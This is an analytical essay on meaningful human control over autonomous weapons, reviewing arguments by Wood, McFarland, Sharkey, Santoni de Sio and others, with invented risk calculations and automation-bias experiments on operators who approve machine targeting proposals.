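Earlier weapons are a poor guide to how large an autonomous weapon's failure could be. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could in theory select and strike a large number of wrong targets, which a catapult stone cannot do.

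There is also little experience with unwatched modern weapons. Wood says that anti-missile and vehicle protection systems often do not require a person in or on the loop, but Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that militaries had people supervise them anyway. The record of these systems therefore provides little evidence of how well they would work unsupervised.

### Setting the limits

If nobody will intervene later, all the control has to come from decisions people make beforehand. The joint Stockholm and Red Cross study includes supervision among its control measures, but without it people have to rely on restrictions on the weapon and on the place where it is used. Restrictions on the weapon can include fail-safe mechanisms that cancel the mission or destroy the weapon if it meets conditions outside its programming. To restrict the place, users of an air-defence system warn civilian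 aircraft and ships by radar and radio to stay out of the area while the system is active.

Wood's example of an anti-tank weapon shows how users can combine several limits. The weapon detects vehicles by radar, sound and ground vibration. It reliably tells tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or large farm machines. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or release it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. They can require every sensor to detect a tank before the weapon fires, although they might have to switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where a tank may barely shake the earth. They can also load a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike. Some limits need no software. For example, a weapon with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away.

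Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks the policy loop is what matters for control. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and sends a weapon that can do so, has willed each strike. Wood calls such weapons "will-extending" and thinks they can leave people with more control than target-recommending software does when the people approving its targets merely defer to it. Wood also rejects the view that a controlled system must respond to moral reasons, since a thermostat responds to none and is still under its owner's control.

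Wood is less clear about how much control is enough. In one passage, Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it in a criminally negligent way. Elsewhere, Wood requires users to know a weapon well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about", which the blind shooter cannot do. The stricter test is the useful one because the control at issue is control over a weapon's effects, and a firm grip on the gun is not enough for that.

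Minefields show how limits set in advance can fail. According to Boulanin and colleagues, signs and fences ultimately did not reduce the danger to civilians. A mine can remain dangerous for decades after the fence around it is gone.

Other writers look for control across a weapon's whole life cycle, from design to use. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a Reaper drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests permission to strike, but fires with one second left while its operator is still deliberating, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and a planner sent it into the area with authority to strike in remote places. Presumably someone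 also decided that it could fire without an answer, or failed to notice that it could.

Trabucco is careful not to say that human judgement at every stage adds up to control. Bo describes control as distributed among many people, including programmers, and notes that the workers who label training data also shape what a system does. All of these people influence the weapon, but perhaps none of them can ensure what it will do. Boulanin and colleagues warn that distributing control may further dilute moral responsibility. The life-cycle view helps identify the decisions that matter, but judging whether they amount to control also requires an estimate of what the weapon will do after release.

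### An invented search

All the numbers in this example are invented. An anti-tank weapon searches an area by itself, examines each object once, and has enough ammunition to attack everything it takes for a tank. The area contains some civilian machines that look like tanks to its sensors. The expected number of wrongful engagements is:

look-alike objects per square kilometre × square kilometres searched × chance of misidentifying each object

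Suppose there are 0.02 look-alikes per square kilometre, the search area is 100 square kilometres, and the weapon has a 5% chance of misidentifying each one. The area then contains two look-alikes on average, so the expected number of wrongful engagements is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, or about one for every ten missions. If the users cut the area to 10 square kilometres, the expected number falls to 0.01, or about one for every hundred missions. To achieve the same reduction over the larger area, a supervisor would have to catch nine mistakes out of ten.

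The calculation does not determine whether 0.1 is acceptable. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* concedes that the rule of distinction cannot reasonably require perfect machines or forbid a commander to take any risk of a mistake. A figure above zero therefore does not make an attack unlawful. The commander still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage and consider whether a feasible precaution would lower the figure.

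The more serious problem is that the estimate is unreliable if its inputs are. The users may have counted farm machines in winter but attack at harvest time, or the local tractors may look more like tanks than the ones in the tests did.

| What the users got wrong | Expected wrongful engagements, 100 km² | Expected wrongful engagements, 10 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The density is really 0.2 per km² | 1 | 0.1 |
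| The chance of error is really 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 10 | 1 |

The smaller area still cuts the risk by a factor of ten, but because the mistakes multiply, a mission expected to go wrong once in a hundred times now produces an average of one wrongful strike each time.

Even a correct average can mislead, because the two look-alikes might be bulldozers on the same building site. If the 10-square-kilometre box includes that site, the expected number is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and shrinking the area has not lowered it.

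A longer flight also raises the risk of a mistaken attack. If the weapon circles for hours and examines a bulldozer ten times, with an independent 5% chance each time of mistaking it for a target, the chance that it attacks that bulldozer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the errors share a cause, such as the bulldozer's shape, repeated examinations add less risk, but the weapon will probably make the same mistake about every bulldozer of that model.

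A cap on the number of engagements is more reliable than any of these estimates, because a weapon with one warhead can strike only once, however badly its users have misjudged the area. But an attentive supervisor might see that the first strike hit a tractor and stop the weapon before the second, which no limit set in advance can do.

### Judgements that go stale

The example works only if a correctly identified tank is always a lawful target. But a commander might release the weapon after judging that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive, and an hour later a family might take shelter beside the tank. Even if the weapon still identifies the tank correctly, the commander's judgement no longer fits the facts. People who are not watching also cannot easily meet their duty to call off an attack that has become disproportionate.

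Boulanin and colleagues argue that when a target is not military by nature, such as a bridge, users cannot keep relying on their original assumptions without real-time control over the surroundings. They add that restrictions programmed into a weapon can at best support the judgements the law requires people to make, and cannot replace them.

Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight, and that users must take more precautions as the gap in time and distance grows. This is true, but it sets no upper limit on the gap. If a weapon operates in a town for ten hours, so much could change that no precaution taken at the start might be enough.

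McFarland's later *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 journal article, finds no legal rule that prescribes a particular amount of human intervention. But the law does imply that people must be able to intervene at least enough to meet whatever legal duties they have. For this they need information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour, and some ability to change that behaviour as circumstances require.

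McFarland proposes to treat this as risk management. The operator of an ordinary weapon has to use it in a certain way, whereas the person responsible for an autonomous weapon has to watch for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely, and respond to them. The risks include software that fails in situations its developers did not plan for, and "runaway failure" when nobody can step in. The article is more cautious than the blog post but does not contradict it, since the post already accepted that some operations may need much direct human involvement.

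On this approach, the need for intervention depends on how much can go wrong before the weapon stops. The unwatched gun that fires only at incoming missiles over a cleared area may need very little, while a drone that searches a town all day needs a lot. If the gun can be controlled without human involvement, then control does not always require it. The Stockholm and Red Cross study allows for this possibility by making an exception for static, predictable settings. But it also describes most combat today as dynamic and complex, so control may still require involvement in most of the attacks that worry people.

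### Involvement for its own sake

Some people want a person involved for reasons other than making the weapon do what its users intend. They argue that the public conscience may reject highly autonomous weapons, that these weapons may erode the dignity of the people they are used against, or that they may make war politically easier by keeping a country's own soldiers out of combat. McFarland concedes at the end of the post that, if such arguments succeed, a minimum level of human involvement may have value as a "standalone requirement", separate from questions of control.

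The dignity argument is the most developed of these. One version draws on Kant's idea that nobody should treat human beings as mere objects; the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) attributes this version to Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told the Geneva meeting in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones" in the sights of such weapons, and Heyns (2017) called the result "death by algorithm". Boulanin and colleagues add that with an unsupervised weapon, nobody can choose to show mercy when the law would allow killing.

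Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, think campaigners should put this argument first. Better technology might one day overcome the objection that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. That objection also seems to imply that machines may kill combatants freely as long as civilians are not harmed.

Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* defends the dignity argument but identifies a weakness that bears on McFarland's first premises. The argument's strongest version works only if the robot itself does the killing. If people kill by means of the robot, as McFarland holds, whether they show their enemies respect depends on convention. Conventions can matter a great deal morally, as customs for treating the dead do, but they differ between societies and change over time.

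The dignity argument also has a problem of scope. Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* notes that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. Amanda Sharkey (2018) also says autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone. An artillery barrage, for example, also kills people without anyone considering them as individuals. And an autonomous gun that shoots down incoming rockets kills nobody if it works as intended. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that even a strict rule requiring a person to reason about every use of force might exempt uninhabited military targets such as these rockets. They also leave open whether approving a machine's proposal would be enough reasoning.

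Heller's dispute with his critics, in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, is about whether human involvement is worth having whatever the consequences. In his 2023 article, he says the critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who does not exist, one who perceives accurately, reasons well and feels no rage or panic. He predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers. In a passage that Schwarz and Renic quote, he describes autonomous fighting as "warfare that eliminates human control". McFarland would say that such warfare does not eliminate human control. Evidently defenders of these weapons can also use "human control" to mean human involvement.

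Schwarz and Renic answer that their case does not depend on humans being good. They doubt that deciding to kill in the moment is morally the same as programming a weapon whose exact targets nobody can know. Heller had compared autonomous weapons with reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing exactly who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that such soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone, and can take responsibility for it in a way no machine can.

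Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks why this should matter to the civilians who die. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it could comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove that it can. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. If a weapon meets it, he wants people out of the loop because they might wrongly overrule the weapon. He says he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if his prediction fails.

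Bo questions whether anyone can compare human and machine error rates, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and armed forces increasingly combine people and software in ways that make it hard to attribute a mistake to either. Heller replies that psychologists have studied human decisions under stress extensively, and that human training has gaps of its own, since no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. Bo's objection still makes Heller's test harder to apply, because a state has to know how often its soldiers are wrong before it can show that a machine is wrong less often.

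Heller says that his position, unlike that of his critics, is falsifiable. His prediction about the technology is, but no test of a weapon could confirm or refute his assumption that only the amount of death and suffering counts. Someone who accepted any figures he might produce could still think that a person should decide when another person dies. But they would have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold that principle. Schwarz and Renic, who also doubt that the machines will ever perform as promised, do not say how many they would accept.

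## The argument that a person can approve an attack without controlling it

People who think a person should decide when another person dies will probably want someone to approve each strike, but a person can approve a strike while deciding very little. Article 36 describes an operator who presses "fire" every time a light comes on. The operator approves every attack, yet exactly the same attacks would happen if an electrical switch did the pressing.

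The example suggests that an approver controls whether strikes hit the right targets only if they would refuse when the target is wrong and their refusal would stop the attack. An operator who approves everything lacks this control. So does one who refuses one proposal in ten at random, because random refusals reduce the number of strikes without changing the proportion that hit the wrong people.

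### What an approver needs

To pass the test, an approver generally needs information that does not come only from the machine, time to consider it, an understanding of how the machine goes wrong, the authority to refuse, and the ability to make a refusal take effect. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* gives a shorter list for people who supervise autonomous systems: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so.

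A person checking a machine's proposed targets needs independent information, because a second opinion that only repeats the first adds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 targets a machine proposes are wrong, and that a person who examined the scene independently would miss one wrong target in ten. If the things that mislead the machine do not also mislead the person, wrongful strikes fall from 5 per hundred proposals to 0.5. If the person sees only the words "rocket launcher" on a screen, they have no grounds for disagreeing, and the figure stays at 5. If they see the same blurred image that misled the machine, the figure will probably be somewhere between 0.5 and 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC, therefore suggest fitting weapons with devices that extend a person's own senses, as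 well as sensors whose software infers which objects are present.

Control most obviously requires time. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a person paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it. Checking whether a target is lawful takes far longer. An operator with two seconds has time to press a button but not to find out whether they should, so their approval does little to show that they controlled the attack.

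An approver also needs to know what kinds of mistake to look for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a well-known image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves. Someone who had watched it label a hundred photographs correctly would have no reason to doubt it when it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Knowledge of a system's mistakes can also go out of date. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, points out that AI systems rely on frequent software updates, which may prevent operators from forming an accurate picture of how the system behaves.

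An approver most needs to understand the machine when they have little other basis for judging a target. Someone with clear live video and plenty of time can reject a bad target without knowing why the machine proposed it, but someone with only a few seconds has to know which proposals to distrust.

An approver who suspects that a target is wrong may still not feel free to refuse it. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, operators are insubordinate if they act too slowly but break the laws of war if they deliberate too little. If officers demand reasons only for refusals, most operators will presumably learn to approve.

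Finally, the refusal has to reach the weapon. According to *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022), the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can continue to its target if it loses its connection to command in the last moments before an attack. A broken radio link or a distracted operator prevents the attack if the weapon needs approval, but lets it go ahead if the operator has only a veto.

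### Sharkey on quick and slow judgement

Noel Sharkey taught campaigners a scale of human supervision that rates approving a target chosen by a machine as unacceptable. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) gave diplomats in Geneva the psychological reasons for this rating. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he distinguishes automatic reasoning, which people use for routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, from deliberative reasoning, which is slower and takes attention and memory. Stress or time pressure easily disrupts deliberation, and people then fall back on automatic reasoning.

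When people reason automatically, they make errors that matter for targeting. They suppress doubt, imagine intentions, favour whatever someone has just suggested, and ignore missing evidence. People loading rakes onto a truck may seem to be loading rifles. A man shooting at a wolf to protect his goats may look hostile to someone who has not noticed the wolf. If an operator first sees such a man inside a box marked as a target, the label already suggests that he is hostile, and the image fits that explanation.

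Sharkey accepts letting a person choose from a program's list of targets if there is time to deliberate, but warns that ranking the list removes some of the benefit, because people in a hurry tend to take the top item. Sharkey also objects to a time-limited veto on legal grounds, because the law presumes that people are civilians in case of doubt, whereas a veto lets the attack go ahead while the operator is still in doubt.

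The paper ends with five conditions for meaningful control. Three repeat demands from ICRAC's 2014 statement: awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes, and a means of stopping the attack quickly. The commander or operator must also take an active mental part and have time to deliberate. These conditions concern the person's situation, while the scale concerns who proposes targets and who responds, so a higher place on the scale doesn't guarantee that more of the conditions are met. An operator with an hour to decide, live video and a working abort button might meet all five conditions while approving a single target that a program proposed. A commander who has one minute to choose among twenty targets ranks higher on the scale but meets fewer of the conditions.

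Sharkey's blanket rejection of approval therefore depends on predicting that the machine's suggestion will impair the operator's deliberation even in good circumstances. Sharkey supports this prediction with research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The prediction may be right, but argument alone cannot establish it. The conditions are the more useful part of the paper, and they fit Peter Asaro's remark to diplomats, on behalf of the same organisation, that "human in the loop" and its variants are too simple.

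### What the person is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini work out what human control requires from three purposes they identify for it. A person should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians. A person's part in the attack should make it possible to hold somebody accountable. And a moral agent, not a machine, should make decisions that affect people's lives.

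One person can serve some of these purposes without the others. Article 36's operator is a human who presses the button and whom investigators can name, but is useless as a fail-safe. If a rule requires only a person's approval, without specifying which purpose it must serve, an army could comply by using an approver who serves none of them well.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also set standards for the quality of human involvement. They say operators should learn in training where the system is likely to fail and how to resist automation bias. Designers should present data in a form people can understand, and the system should be able to explain its proposals. In 2019 they thought that deep neural networks, the kind of AI behind most image recognition, mostly could not meet these demands, and they concluded that weapons failing to meet them are incompatible with meaningful human control.

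Such explanations may help less than Amoroso and Tamburrini hope. A machine's explanation of why it chose a target comes from the same machine that made the choice, and a fluent explanation of a mistake may make an operator more willing to accept the mistake. The operator still needs a way to check the explanation against the scene.

Unlike Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini would sometimes accept mere approval. Their default rule is that a person must select the targets, if necessary from a list of suggestions, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. One exception covers targets that planners have already identified and assessed. The approver then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, which is much easier than judging an unfamiliar object. This seems better than rejecting approval altogether, because it takes into account how much people have already decided.

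They would go further for guns that defend people against incoming shells and rockets, and accept a veto. They recognise that operators of these guns may have no time for explanations, and suggest that colours on a screen could show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. An operator who must respond to a coloured symbol within a second is in a similar position to Article 36's operator with the light.

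### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, have a more general theory of why being in the loop is not enough. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can violate the first condition by stopping someone from acting on reasons they accept, and brainwashing violates the second by making someone act on reasons that are not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

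Their tracking condition requires the decision-making system, which includes the operator and the interface as well as the software, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false.

In one of their examples, a television viewer leaves the room when Federer is about to win the Wimbledon final, returns to see him serving for the match, and switches off, sure that he has won. In fact rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer won. He goes on to win this year's too, so the viewer is right, but would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. An operator who approves a lawful target based only on the machine's assessment is in a similar position, because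 even a hundred correct approvals do not show that the operator would have refused an unlawful target.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. The person need not be present at the attack, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash can trace back to the decision to drink.

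A hypothetical drone searches for trucks carrying rocket launchers and asks an operator to approve each strike, but its software responds to long tubes on the back of a truck. It therefore proposes to attack a builder's truck loaded with pipes. An operator with a clear picture and enough time would refuse, so the whole system, including the operator, would meet the tracking condition in this respect. An operator who sees only an outline and a confidence score would approve, and the system would then be tracking tubes instead of launchers.

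Tracing can fail even when several people each know part of what matters. Suppose the engineers know that the drone can mistake pipes for launchers, but assume that the commander will keep it away from building sites. The commander accepts responsibility for the drone's attacks but believes that it recognises launchers, and the operator trusts them both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers and commanders. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intends to misuse it. Adding another person to approve attacks does not help unless that person learns that the drone can mistake pipes for launchers.

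If the engineers explained the problem, and the commander sent the drone only to a stretch of desert where the army had confirmed there were no civilian trucks, the drone might meet both conditions without anyone approving individual strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that future weapons might do this, though they thought the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on a complicated battlefield. Their theory thus counts against the necessity claim as well as the sufficiency claim.

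The theory does not settle how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or exactly whose reasons count. Under the theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can still have meaningful control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because it makes the commander clearly culpable. But it means a treaty requiring meaningful human control in their sense would still need separate rules to protect civilians.

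### How machines shape the people who approve

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that people and targeting systems form what Katherine Hayles calls a "cognitive assemblage", in which each affects how the other makes decisions. She therefore rejects the idea that an operator's judgement is something separate that the operator brings to the machine.

Schwarz identifies three ways in which AI limits its operators. The cognitive limit is that people readily defer to computers and attribute expertise to machines whose workings they cannot see. The epistemic limit is that software represents only what developers can turn into data, and operators may be unable to tell what is missing. The temporal limit is that a fast system leaves little time to think and creates a sense that someone must act. For example, the US Army designed its ATLAS programme to let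 vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster. ATLAS gives the crew a list of "objects of interest", and the crew decides which are hostile, but the list has already influenced where they look.

To show why this matters morally, Schwarz compares a biased machine with a biased commander. An operator may know a commander's prejudices and challenge an order that reflects them, but may not know that a system's training data contain the same prejudice. The comparison is fair when the operator knows the commander well, but weaker when orders come from strangers. Testers can also examine a machine's errors more systematically than a commander's.

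Schwarz's argument may also prove too much. Maps, binoculars and radar also select what soldiers notice, and nobody concludes that soldiers who use them have lost control. The argument does show that a tool can weaken an operator's judgement, but whether it does so enough to remove control depends on the tool and the operator. Schwarz doubts that morally adequate control over AI weapons is possible, but concedes that training and experience might overcome some of the cognitive limits. Schwarz also thinks meaningful human control is worth keeping as a legal concept because it can protect a minimum of human involvement.

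Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, describes how approval can lose its value during a system's development. CODE, an American programme for groups of cooperating drones, appears to give a person three opportunities for control: drawing the search area, confirming each target and accepting the plan of attack. Developers test such systems with operators in place and, if the results are not accurate enough, change the display or the training until operators accept the right answer more often.

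Davidovic imagines testers who wrongly reject a lawful target because something next to it looks like a school bus but is not one. Developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers begin to agree with the machine. The combined system is now more accurate in tests, but its operators have less reason to disagree with the machine. If the object next to a target in the field is a school bus, the developers may have removed the one detail that would have made the operator refuse.

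Not all such adjustments weaken control, since a clearer display can also make mistakes easier to spot. The effect depends largely on whether developers test operators with wrong proposals as well as right ones and count correct refusals as successes. If they measure only how often operators accept good proposals, an operator who approves everything gets a perfect score.

### Blame without control

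After a strike goes wrong, investigators and journalists can easily find out who approved it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why that person may not have had control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for the nearest operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the system's reputation.

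Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The reactor shut down automatically after a fault, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from a separate tank, which remained full. They believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

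Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that began the accident but had not shut down the reactor, and the designers had built a control room that did not adequately show the operators what was happening. Newspapers nonetheless blamed human error. The operators had the power to change the outcome and used it, but they lacked accurate information and made the accident worse. A local journalist, Mike Gray, later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps on.

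Elish's cases are civilian, and military law can also hold commanders responsible for what their subordinates do, so the operator may not always take all the blame. But the cases still show a problem with relying on approval for accountability. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An approver who could not have known that a target was wrong is therefore hard to hold criminally responsible. If investigators blame the approver anyway, they may overlook the people who designed the display or set the pace of the attacks.

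### Stronger involvement or better tests

Kozlovski (2025) writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that scholars have converged on the idea that "mere" human control is insufficient. Both supporters of a ban, such as Sharkey, and people who would permit some autonomous weapons, such as Cummings, accept this. They disagree about what to do when a person approves an attack without controlling it. Some would strengthen the person's role in the attack, while others would judge the weapon by how well it performs.

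Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, is among those who want to strengthen human involvement. He thinks "meaningful" human control has become too vague a term to be useful and that "mindful" human control would be better. He says users must be attentive and deliberate, and must notice when tiredness, emotion or prejudice is affecting their judgement, so having a "kill-switch that you'll never touch" is not enough. He also suggests interfaces that force users to think, for example by making them use other sources to check that no civilians are nearby before they can approve a target.

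The required cross-check is the best part of this proposal because it would give the approver independent information, which mindfulness alone would not. Article 36's operator could concentrate fully on the light and still know nothing about the target. Mindfulness is also hard to verify. Holland Michel suggests that investigators could ask whether a user was attentive and whether they trusted the AI uncritically. But if the system gave the user no way to check it, those questions could make the user the kind of scapegoat Elish describes.

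Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Cummings doubts that the last person involved in an attack usually controls much, even with conventional weapons. Before a pilot bombs a planned target such as a building, a team selects it days or weeks ahead, and a senior official authorises it after consulting lawyers. The pilot can still call off the attack if civilians appear, but is busy flying the aircraft and watching for missiles. Cummings therefore places the most meaningful control in the final approval of the target, so approval can amount to control if the person approving has the time and information to exercise it.

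Cummings proposes certification at two levels. People would certify a target as legitimate under stated conditions, and developers would have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. Manufacturers and armed forces would bear the burden of proof, and the United States would stop indemnifying manufacturers for battlefield accidents. In 2019 Cummings thought that cruise missiles could meet this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that no weapon relying on machine learning could meet it against moving ones.

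Certification avoids relying on one hurried operator, but it relies on tests instead. Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not know how to predict when image-recognition software will misidentify something in unfamiliar conditions. Until they do, certification may give people false reassurance, just as an operator's approval of a strike can.

Davidovic also judges systems by their results, and argues that if a weapon works more safely without a person in the loop, safety is not a good reason to keep one there. But if approval is an illusion, Davidovic thinks armies may need to find another way to govern the weapon, or decide not to use AI for that purpose at all, rather than simply automate more.

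### Is an imperfect check better than none?

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this and reply that even a weak check will sometimes stop a wrongful attack. An approver who catches only one mistake in five would still stop one of every five attacks on wrong targets. Requiring approval also slows attacks to closer to human speed, which Amoroso and Tamburrini count as a benefit for international stability.

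This is a good reason to keep a person in many systems, but it assumes the person's presence changes nothing else. A commander who trusts the approver to catch mistakes might let the machine search more crowded areas or propose less certain targets. If the number of wrong proposals rises from five to ten, an approver who still catches one in five lets eight through, three more than the machine would have struck alone under the old restrictions. For this approver, a 25% rise in wrong proposals is enough to cancel the benefit, since four-fifths of 6.25 is five.

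The reply also assumes that the approver does not introduce new errors. This is more plausible when the person can only refuse an attack than when the person can also add targets or override a machine that has correctly identified civilians. A mistaken refusal does not kill anyone directly, although it may leave a rocket launcher free to fire. The Three Mile Island operators had the more dangerous kind of power, because they could override a safety system that was working.

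Finally, human approval may displace a better safeguard. Davidovic worries that people who overstate what human control can achieve will neglect other safeguards. An army with an approver in every control room may see less need to pay for realistic testing or to limit the areas its weapons search. Anyone defending an imperfect check should therefore compare the weapon and its approver with the safeguards the army would otherwise have used, rather than with the same weapon operating without an approver.

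## What experiments show about people who approve machine recommendations

A reviewer makes attacks more accurate only by rejecting wrong targets more often than right ones. The size of the improvement depends on three numbers: the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong (e), the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects (d), and the share of right proposals that the reviewer also rejects (f). The share of approved targets that are wrong is then:

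e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The share of approved targets that are wrong is the number of wrong targets approved divided by the total number approved. In a hypothetical case, a machine proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the 900 right ones. The reviewer then approves 855 right targets, plus some wrong ones.

| Wrong proposals the reviewer rejects | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
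|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.3% |

The reviewer in the top row is involved, and may look conscientious for turning down 50 proposals, but doesn't make the attacks any more accurate. The same is true of an operator who refuses at random. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the wrong targets and 20% of the right ones even makes the list worse, raising the share of wrong targets to 11.7%.

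The number of wrong targets approved matters as well as their share of the list. A very cautious reviewer who rejects 80% of the wrong targets and half of the right ones approves a list that is 4.3% wrong. That is a higher share than in the bottom row of the table, although each reviewer approves 20 wrong targets.

An ideal experiment would therefore measure both rejection rates. Many measure something simpler, such as how often people agree with the machine. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because frequent agreement is sensible if the machine is usually right, and frequent refusal may reflect indiscriminate suspicion.

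### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the worst results for human approval, from two simulated drone missions. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave an answer, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

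The robot disagreed with participants at random, half the time, whether or not they were right. The 135 people in the first experiment still changed their identification after 58.3% of the disagreements, and the 423 people in the second, held online, did so after 67.3%. They reversed their decisions about firing at similar rates, 61.9% in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%. The last figure is worse than tossing a coin. This is possible because most first answers were right, so most of the robot's disagreements were wrong.

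Participants were somewhat selective about when they deferred to the machine. They changed their answers more readily when they had been wrong, and they were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. That reluctance is valuable because the approver's most important job is to resist when a machine wrongly labels someone an enemy. Participants were also more likely to keep answers they were confident in. In the first experiment, those who kept their answers had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed them.

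The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projected one. In the online experiment, participants changed 65.1% of the answers that a plain machine contradicted in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. The finding may therefore apply to military software, which rarely looks human.

The task probably explains much of the deference. Participants could study the final picture for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the answer. They had only a shaky memory to check the robot's opinion against, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. They lacked the independent information an approver needs, so deferring to a second opinion was not obviously foolish. They were more like an operator who sees only a label and a score than one who has clear live video. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not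 intend the task to model real target identification.

### Identifying aircraft

In an earlier experiment, participants could often check the advice for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings, wing tips and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answers. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

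Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. This figure includes cases where the adviser agreed with them, so the rate after a disagreement was presumably higher. How often they changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience using it). The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

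People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none. Changing an answer can be the right choice, though, when good advice leads someone to correct a mistake.

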